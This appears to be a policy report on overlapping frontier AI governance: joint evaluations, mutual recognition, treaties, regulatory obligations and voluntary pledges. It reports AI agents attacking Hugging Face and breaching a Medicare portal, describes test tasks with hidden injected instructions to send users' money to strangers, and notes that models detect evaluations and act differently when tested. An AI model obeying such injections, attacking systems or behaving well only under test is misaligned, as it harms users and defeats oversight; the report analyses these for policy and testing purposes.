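The Paris Declaration gave a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national testing bodies but has no power over developers. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", which fits the network's work on methods.

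Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, they ran one model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to learn how differences in method affected the results.

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, which tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on automated scoring could misjudge how safe a model was in some languages. The members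 recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

These findings shaped the third exercise, on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. Britain led a part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, split evenly between the two risks, in English and eight other languages. Most tasks came from public test collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

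There were three kinds of task:

- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse
- a harmless request in which a file contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent should ignore
- a harmless request with a trap in it, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contains a password

An agent failed if it leaked the password or refused a harmless request. Penalizing refusals is sensible because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by doing nothing. The tools were simulated, which prevented agents from sending real money but made the tests less realistic.

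Two AI models judged whether the agent had passed on each attempt, and then human reviewers did the same. The researchers calculated each AI judge's discrepancy rate, which is the percentage of tasks on which it disagreed with the reviewers, excluding tasks the reviewers could not assess. The reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have nudged them towards agreement and made the AI judges look more accurate than they were.

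Seah and colleagues were mainly studying how to test agents, and they identify the models only by letters. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks because tools are code, and the members had to decide which parts a programmer in each country would really write in the local language. They also found few public tests made for agents, so they had to rewrite some questions designed for chatbots. These lessons help future testers, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular product is safe.

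Countries can also take part in a joint test without having equal control over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the documented role of every member in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating answers to designing tasks, but the records do not show it running a model. The records may be incomplete, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. The finding still matters for the September call, which Kenya's president signed, because an evaluation is hard for a country to trust if it must rely on others for computing power, model access and scoring rules.

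The United States is a member of the network but did not join its third exercise. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests and for rigorous measurement. CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting and was drafting its own guidance on automated tests, so it may influence the network's methods even when it does not join a test.

### Accepting another country's tests

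Shared testing methods could eventually lead to mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. This would save developers time, and countries without a well-equipped institute could use results from countries that have one.

Chemical regulation offers a good model for AI. Under an OECD agreement from 1981, a member country must accept safety data from another member's laboratory if the laboratory used agreed test methods and followed rules on good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and countries review one another's inspectors. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Under a similar agreement for AI, Japan could accept British test results and still decide which systems Japanese customers may use.

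Suppose Japan wanted to rely on the UK institute's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Japanese officials would need to know the test conditions, including the setup error, and whether the institute had tested the version sold in Japan. They would want the full logs of some attempts to check the scoring. The two governments would also have to agree on when a model update would make the result out of date.

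The network took a step in this direction in July 2026 with its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes advice on setting an evaluation's aims and choosing tests. Besides agreed methods, recognition would require the members to inspect one another's work, as the OECD countries do, and to find a way to reject an institute whose tests were poor.

Classified results are a harder obstacle. Under Trump's order of June 2026, American officials measure a model's hacking ability on secret benchmarks. They could tell an ally that a model had passed, but the ally could not know whether the model was safe or the test was easy without seeing the questions and the scoring.

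Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States could still share the secret results because they already exchange intelligence, but Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are not part of that arrangement. If recognition were based on classified tests, some members of the network could therefore examine the evidence, while others would have to trust the results without seeing it. The Paris promise to publish non-sensitive findings does not solve this problem, since it excludes the results that matter most for national security.

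Computer security has had the same difficulty. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, more than 30 countries accept one another's certificates for secure products such as firewalls. Since 2014 they have generally accepted only certificates based on basic levels of testing or on tests they designed together, and a country can refuse a certificate when the product will protect classified information. A similar arrangement may be realistic for AI, with governments recognising one another's tests for fraud, privacy and ordinary jailbreaks but keeping their own for biological weapons and advanced hacking. A smaller country would then rely on other governments for the biological weapons and hacking tests, which it is least able to run itself.

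### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies can also report on their AI practices in a common format. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

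Google, which the Paris Declaration did not reach, has reported under the framework. Readers can also compare two companies' answers to the same question, which makes vague answers easier to spot. But the framework has much the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because the OECD does not check whether the answers are true and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

### The Council of Europe convention

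Unlike these voluntary arrangements, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty's duties, and the treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. More than a dozen governments signed in the first year, but fewer than five ratified.

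States that ratify must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also make sure people can challenge important decisions made with AI, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This last duty is the closest any of these arrangements comes to a mutual limit, but each state decides for itself whether a moratorium or ban is needed.

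The convention leaves wide gaps in its coverage of frontier models. Its duties apply fully to public authorities, but a state may deal with private companies through "other appropriate measures", which could be much weaker than a law. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might fall within that exception if it exposed people's private data. Even then, a victim could not take OpenAI to an international court under the convention. The member states report to a conference of their own representatives, which can discuss a problem but cannot fine anyone or inspect a laboratory.

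### A network or a central body

Political scientists call a collection of arrangements like this a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 for overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none of them in charge. In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert Keohane and Victor argued that a regime complex can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty, because states can go ahead on one part of a problem before they agree on another.

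In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for governing AI through a network of institutions rather than a central authority. They think that nobody understands the technology well enough to design a central authority, and that different problems need different groups of countries. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Some institutions would duplicate others' work, which they see as a series of useful experiments.

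Kerry and colleagues are right that a loose network can move quickly. Governments produced the September call and the Paris Declaration within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, while a treaty would probably have taken years. But the internet comparison suits some tasks better than others. Duplication helps when several institutes look for the same flaw, because only one has to find it. But a dozen countries achieve little by restricting a dangerous model if another country lets anyone download it. Kerry and colleagues also concede that the internet's loose governance left security and privacy to be added later, which is a worrying precedent for AI because its first serious accident could be large.

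People who worry most about such an accident tend to want a central body with the power to inspect. UN secretary-general António Guterres, Sam Altman and two of Altman's OpenAI co-founders have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). More than 400 scientists, including two of the field's "godfathers", have since demanded an international governance body, according to *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

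The IAEA's inspectors check a country's declared nuclear material against its records, using measurements, seals and cameras. If the figures don't add up, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because inspectors had visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. In 1997 it introduced a new agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each country could choose whether to accept it.

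An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector. Officials could easily find large data centres and count the chips inside, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while a nuclear weapon always needs a certain minimum of uranium or plutonium. A model's weights also fit on a few hard drives, so a government could hide a copy far more easily than a reactor. Inspectors would have to look at training methods and test results, and Anthropic did not let even METR publish much of what it saw about these. The US and Chinese governments would each fear that an inspector might pass such secrets to the other.

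In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way around part of this problem. An international organisation would assess countries instead of companies, checking whether each government had adequate rules for its AI developers and enforced them. Members would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed, or to export AI chips to them. Aviation already works partly this way. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose supervision falls short. The proposed organisation would see fewer trade secrets than one that assessed companies directly, and governments would have a commercial reason to pass.

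The institution in the September call could grow into such a body, because its backers want it to set standards and help with verification but did not ask it to inspect laboratories itself. It could also use the evaluation network's methods instead of replacing the network. The trade penalties would be the difficult part, because if the United States failed an assessment, members would have to give up the leading American models and the chips their own companies depend on. Few of the September signatories could manage without them.

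## Where the layers duplicate, conflict and leave gaps

A developer that sells one model in several places faces most of the layers at once. Suppose a large American company releases a model in California, New York, Britain and the EU on 15 January 2027. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, more than every legal threshold, and has signed the same agreements as OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act will have been in effect for two weeks. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so the company can't avoid it by keeping its engineers in California.

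### One model, 13 obligations

Before the release, the company carries out one thorough risk assessment. It covers help with biological and other weapons, hacking, and escape from human control. The table lists the company's obligations and promises, and how much of each the assessment could fulfill.

| Obligation | Basis | Could one assessment serve? | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
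| Safety framework | Law in California and New York; EU Code | Yes | Add the Code's measurable risk tiers |
| Public report on the new model | Law in California and New York | Yes | Summarise the results and remove secrets |
| Model report to the AI Office | EU Code | Yes | Add harmful manipulation and fuller evidence |
| Statement of abilities, limits and known risks | Paris Declaration | Yes | Probably nothing beyond the public report |
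| Summary of risks from internal use | California law | Partly | Assess use by its own staff and agents, normally every three months |
| Notice of a model above the EU threshold | EU law | No | Estimate its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Technical documents, copyright policy, training-data summary | EU law | No | Write each one |
| Disclosures to the state | New York law | No | File them with the new office |
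| Tests by CAISI | Contract | No | Provide a version with fewer safeguards |
| Tests by UK AISI | Contract | No | Provide access under a separate contract |
| Classified hacking benchmarks | Voluntary federal framework | No | Give officials up to 30 days' access if the model is "covered" |
| Outside evaluation | EU Code | No | Let independent evaluators run their own tests |
| Outside audit | Joint Commitment | No | Open its records and staff to an auditor |

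The table leaves out incident reports, which the company has to file only if something goes wrong, and vaguer pledges such as the Dumfries House Principles, which would add little work.

The documents overlap so much that the company can write four of them from the same material. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published safety policies, and California and New York now require very similar documents. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a framework under SB 53 must incorporate national and international standards, so the company can use it to describe how it follows the EU Code.

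A developer that needs a safety framework for both California and the EU should write the European version first. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, models that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, and models that evade control. It omits harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code includes. The developer can quickly remove the manipulation chapter for California, but having to test a finished model for manipulation to meet EU requirements could delay the European launch.

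The release on 15 January also falls between two deadlines in the Joint Commitment. The company should have hired an auditor by 31 December, but it has until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards, so the auditor might have no standards to check the model against at release. Even with standards in place, a new auditor would be very unlikely to finish before the launch, since METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic.

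How much this matters depends on the size of the company. Some participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that reconciling overlapping duties takes effort that organisations could put into improving their safety practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffer most. This is a good argument about AI rules in general, but it is weaker here because the fullest American duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to prepare several versions of a report.

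### Where one rule gets in the way of another

Some obligations are hard to meet at the same time. The AI Office can ask how the company tested its model's hacking ability, while American officials may have measured the same ability on classified benchmarks. The company could not lawfully send those results to the AI Office, and most of its own staff may know only whether the model counted as "covered". The company would have to rely on unclassified tests, or the AI Office would have to run its own.

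The American scheme could also bring forward the company's European deadlines, because trusted partners get a covered model before the public does. If one partner is a bank in Frankfurt, giving it the model may count as placing the model on the EU market, since the AI Act counts commercial supply even when it is free. The company's European documents would then be due before the public launch. The company could avoid this by choosing only American partners, but European banks would then have less time to find flaws in their systems before criminals got the model.

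State lawmakers are encouraging AI developers to coordinate on slowing down, while antitrust law discourages it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California frontier laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and let third parties verify. Fifteen days later, subscribers sued four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A state can sometimes shield an agreement between rivals from federal antitrust law by adopting it as policy and supervising it closely, but a statement by five legislators does neither. A company that followed their advice would be taking a legal risk that the legislators had no power to remove.

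The federal government also opposes the states' AI laws. Eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). State rules on frontier models have since become more consistent, because Hochul thought the original bill lacked "adequate specificity" and had it aligned with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies covered by both laws must comply with both in January unless Congress or a court intervenes.

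### Who has signed what

The company in the example had signed everything, which is unusual. Only OpenAI and Anthropic take part in all four main voluntary arrangements.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI testing agreement | Joint Commitment | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
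| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral, Cohere | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

If Google finds a jailbreak that also works on xAI's Grok, the Forum's 2025 agreement gives it no channel for warning xAI. Meta and Amazon have no announced agreement with CAISI, so the government might not test their models before customers use them. Microsoft and Amazon have not promised the White House an outside audit. Google, Meta and xAI have not made the Paris promise to build ways of shutting a model down during training. Some of these companies may do these things anyway, but they have made no public commitment that outsiders can hold them to.

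The Chinese developers are outside all four arrangements, one of which partly works against them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation. That makes American and Chinese engineers less likely to use the Forum to warn each other about a dangerous flaw. CAISI can still download a Chinese open model and test it without the developer's consent, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but only after the model has been published and can no longer be recalled.

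The number of "yes" entries is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI has the most, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare portal. It may have signed so many commitments partly because it is under heavy scrutiny. The voluntary layers also mostly cover a few willing companies, and any developer can stay out of all of them, a gap that only law could close. The EU's AI Act applies to Meta, Mistral and Alibaba if they put a model on the European market, whatever they have signed, although the Commission would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese company with few European assets.

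### Do more layers make a model safer?

Engineers often protect a system with several imperfect barriers, because a fault has to get past all of them to do harm. Suppose three layers check a model and each misses 20% of its dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of the flaws get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is a strong argument for having many layers.

But the mistakes may not be independent. Suppose half of each layer's misses come from one shared blind spot, such as reliance on data that the developer supplies. One flaw in ten then lies in the blind spot, and every layer misses it. Each layer also misses about 11% of the remaining flaws, which brings its total back to 20%. The general formula is

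share missed by all = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))^n

where s is the share of flaws in the blind spot, m is the share that each layer misses in total, and n is the number of layers. With s = 0.1, m = 0.2 and n = 3, the answer is about 0.101. Roughly 10% of the flaws get through, more than 12 times as many as when the layers are independent.

The same arithmetic shows which extra layers are worth having.

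| Layers | Flaws that all of them miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 8 |
| Three layers with the shared blind spot | 101 |
| Four layers with the shared blind spot | 100 |
| Three with the blind spot, plus an independent one that misses half of all flaws | 51 |
| Two with the blind spot, plus an independent one that misses 20% | 22 |

A fourth layer of the same kind catches only one more flaw in 1,000, but a much less capable fourth layer halves the number of flaws that get through if its mistakes are independent of the other layers' mistakes. A government or company deciding where to spend money on oversight should therefore consider where a new evaluator will get its evidence before considering how skilled it is.

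The percentages are invented, but aviation has had a real failure of this kind. The US regulator relied heavily on Boeing's own safety analysis of the 737 MAX's new flight-control system, and many foreign regulators relied on the American approval. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the regulator. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Countries that accepted each other's AI tests without seeing the evidence would run a similar risk.

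The layers of frontier AI governance may share a blind spot, because California's release report, the EU's model report and much of METR's work all draw on tests that the developer designed and ran. If those tests miss one way a model could help someone make a virus, all three documents may repeat the omission, and each will appear to confirm the others.

A model that behaves differently when tested can also mislead several layers at once. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change how they act, and that access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. He compares this with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use in sentencing. COMPAS's method is a trade secret, but any trained statistician could check it if disclosure were ordered. Disclosure would not help with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The company,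 CAISI and an outside auditor could all report the same reassuring result. Monitoring of real use and reports from victims would be more informative. Hugging Face, for example, used its own records to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done.

A body that finds a flaw may have no power to act on it. CAISI might discover that a model's safeguards fail easily, but it cannot stop the release. California's attorney general could sue over a misleading release report, but might never see CAISI's result. The calculation above would count the flaw as caught, even though the model would still reach the public unchanged. Adding another evaluator without powers would not close this gap between layers.

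Layers that share evidence can still do different jobs. One may publish a result, another may punish a false statement, and another may compensate victims. A regulator that reads only the developer's report can still sue if the report is false, which gives the company a reason to be honest. The calculation is about detecting flaws, so it supports adding independent evidence but doesn't prove that the other layers are useless.

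### When a pledge takes the place of a law

Layers can also weaken one another politically. If companies appear to have dealt with a problem, voters and legislators may lose interest in regulating it. A company gains from a pledge whenever

cost of the pledge < expected cost of regulation without it − expected cost of regulation with it

where the expected cost is the chance of a law multiplied by what the law would cost the company.

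Suppose a testing law would cost the leading developers $400 million and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $160 million. If they sign a pledge that costs $20 million to keep, and this lowers the chance of a law to 25%, the law's expected cost falls to $100 million. That saves them $60 million, so after the cost of the pledge they come out $40 million ahead, even if they keep every promise.

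The public may also lose from this bargain. Suppose the law would prevent $2 billion of harm, and the pledge would prevent $100 million but add nothing once a law is in force. Without the pledge, a 40% chance of a law gives the public an expected $800 million of protection. With the pledge, the chance of a law falls to 25%, and the expected protection is $575 million (25% of $2 billion plus 75% of $100 million). For the public to break even, the pledge would have to prevent $400 million of harm, a fifth of what the law would prevent. But if the pledge left the chance of a law at 40%, even $100 million of prevented harm would make the public better off. The argument therefore depends on whether pledges reduce support for laws.

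Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether voluntary programmes reduce support for strict rules. They asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In a weak programme, plastic containers would have 30% recycled content, and in a strong one 70%. Either half or all of the companies in the industry took part.

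Modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation, especially when every company joined. In simulations of the political outcome reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary programme, 4% when all the companies joined a strong programme, and 16% when they all joined a weak one. The weak programme therefore had about four-fifths of the political effect of the strong one. An industry that wants to avoid a law seems to gain more from getting every company to join than from making stronger commitments.

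*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) extends the finding from hypothetical plastic containers to a Swiss referendum on companies' conduct in other countries. In the mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delay does more harm in AI than in packaging, because developers may release several generations of models while legislators wait to see how a pledge works out.

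In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) reported two studies with an apparently opposite result. A company's announcement that it would change a practice could increase support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's politics. The findings may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. A pledge could therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies it, and harder to pass a stricter one.

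That would fit the history of SB 53, which kept the requirement for safety frameworks, which developers already published, but dropped the one for outside audits, which most had not yet promised. Pledges may also have contributed to the lack of a federal law on frontier models. Trump's opposition to regulation and ordinary deadlock in Congress contributed too, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

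Duball took the September accord to mean that the United States would keep relying on self-regulation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Six of the eight American developers in the table above signed it. Malhotra's evidence suggests that such broad participation could reduce the demand for a law, even though the accord left companies wide discretion.

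The strongest evidence against simple displacement is that the companies' leaders have asked for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan within a five-week period, and that all three wanted rules for frontier models soon. Their requests may be sincere, since each man has reason to fear a careless competitor. But a company can also benefit from asking for a law it helps write, particularly if the law overrides stricter state rules. In the formula above, a weaker law reduces the expected cost of regulation, just as a less likely one does.

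Public attitudes to AI may also differ from attitudes to packaging. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, but that trust in technology companies made no significant difference. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, while those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. If perceived risk matters more than trust, a reassuring pledge may help the AI industry less than it would help other industries, and another escaped agent could quickly undo its effect.

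Legislators can reduce the risk that a voluntary pledge takes the place of legislation by treating the pledge as temporary from the start. They could schedule a vote on the same subject for a year after the signing, when they would know which promises the companies had kept. Bores and colleagues took a simpler precaution by stating that their pacing framework would not replace government action.

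### Reducing the overlap, and what it would cost

Common definitions would be the easiest improvement. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe wanted shared terms for incidents that clearly distinguish a near miss from a failure. They also wanted shared definitions of words such as "safety" and "security", whose meanings shift. New York has already adopted California's definition of a covered model, which spares developers a second calculation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill also had a test based on training costs above $100 million, which was later dropped.

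It also leaves dangerous models trained with less compute outside both states' rules. Tanner's participants had a related worry that governments seeking agreement would settle on the weakest rule anyone would accept. Governments could avoid much of this by sharing definitions but setting their own thresholds. For example, they could all count compute the same way but choose different levels at which duties begin.

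A single filing for several regulators would save more work. Drug companies already have something close to it, because regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed in 2000 on a common format for applications to sell a medicine. Most of the document is the same everywhere, with one section for each region's own requirements. Each regulator still reads the evidence and makes its own decision.

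For AI, the shared part could describe the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the test results. Separate sections would contain Europe's training-data summary, California's account of internal use and New York's disclosures. In the release case, the company would prepare one main document for the framework and the reports, and update it once when the model changed. Tanner's participants suggested a milder version, a published map showing which duties a company meets by following a particular standard. Neither approach would require every country to adopt the same law.

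The main difficulty with a shared filing is confidentiality. The AI Office receives details that California's public report leaves out, and a company might disclose less to every regulator if it expected one of them to publish the filing or lose it to hackers. A mistake in the common section would also reach every regulator. Access controls could help with confidentiality. To guard against shared mistakes, each regulator would need to question the company separately and keep the power to demand more information.

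A lead agency could go further by coordinating tests, receiving incident reports and deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reviews AI medical devices before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards and can order recalls. Rost rates its accountability for these devices as "strong", though the rating is one researcher's judgement and most of the devices do a single narrow task. A frontier AI agency with similar powers could order developers to fix worrying problems found in testing.

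It would also be a single point of failure, because other regulators might be unable to step in if the agency was slow, badly informed or under political pressure. Europe's data protection law gives the lead on a cross-border case to the country where a company has its main base, which made Ireland responsible for many of the largest technology companies. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million. Other countries' regulators objected, a joint board ordered Ireland to reconsider, and in 2021 Ireland raised the fine to €225 million. An American version of this check could let a state attorney general demand a reason when the lead agency declined to act, and go to court if the answer was inadequate.

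Agreement on such an agency seems unlikely for now. The three company leaders disagree about how much power the federal government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June also gave developers and civil society groups reason to fear an agency that answers to the White House. Giving a lead agency the power to order changes would be worthwhile only if it had published standards and a right of appeal.

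Finally, each layer could get at least some evidence from a source the others do not use. The auditor could choose which internal records to read, CAISI could run its classified tests, and UK AISI could keep building its own simulated networks. California could interview employees and victims. A regulator could still read the shared filing, but would have another way to discover errors in it. This would deliberately keep some of the repetition in the release case, because repeated tests can catch mistakes copied from one filing to another.

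The shortage of qualified evaluators and the risk of theft are bigger obstacles to outside testing than money. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person's working year. Even at $500,000 a year for each expert, that labour would cost about $265,000, around 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. The developer's own time and the computing for tests would add to that. Each additional evaluator who sees an unreleased model gives thieves another person to target. A developer could reduce that risk by having outsiders work on its own secure machines, as long as it didn't also control which tests they ran.
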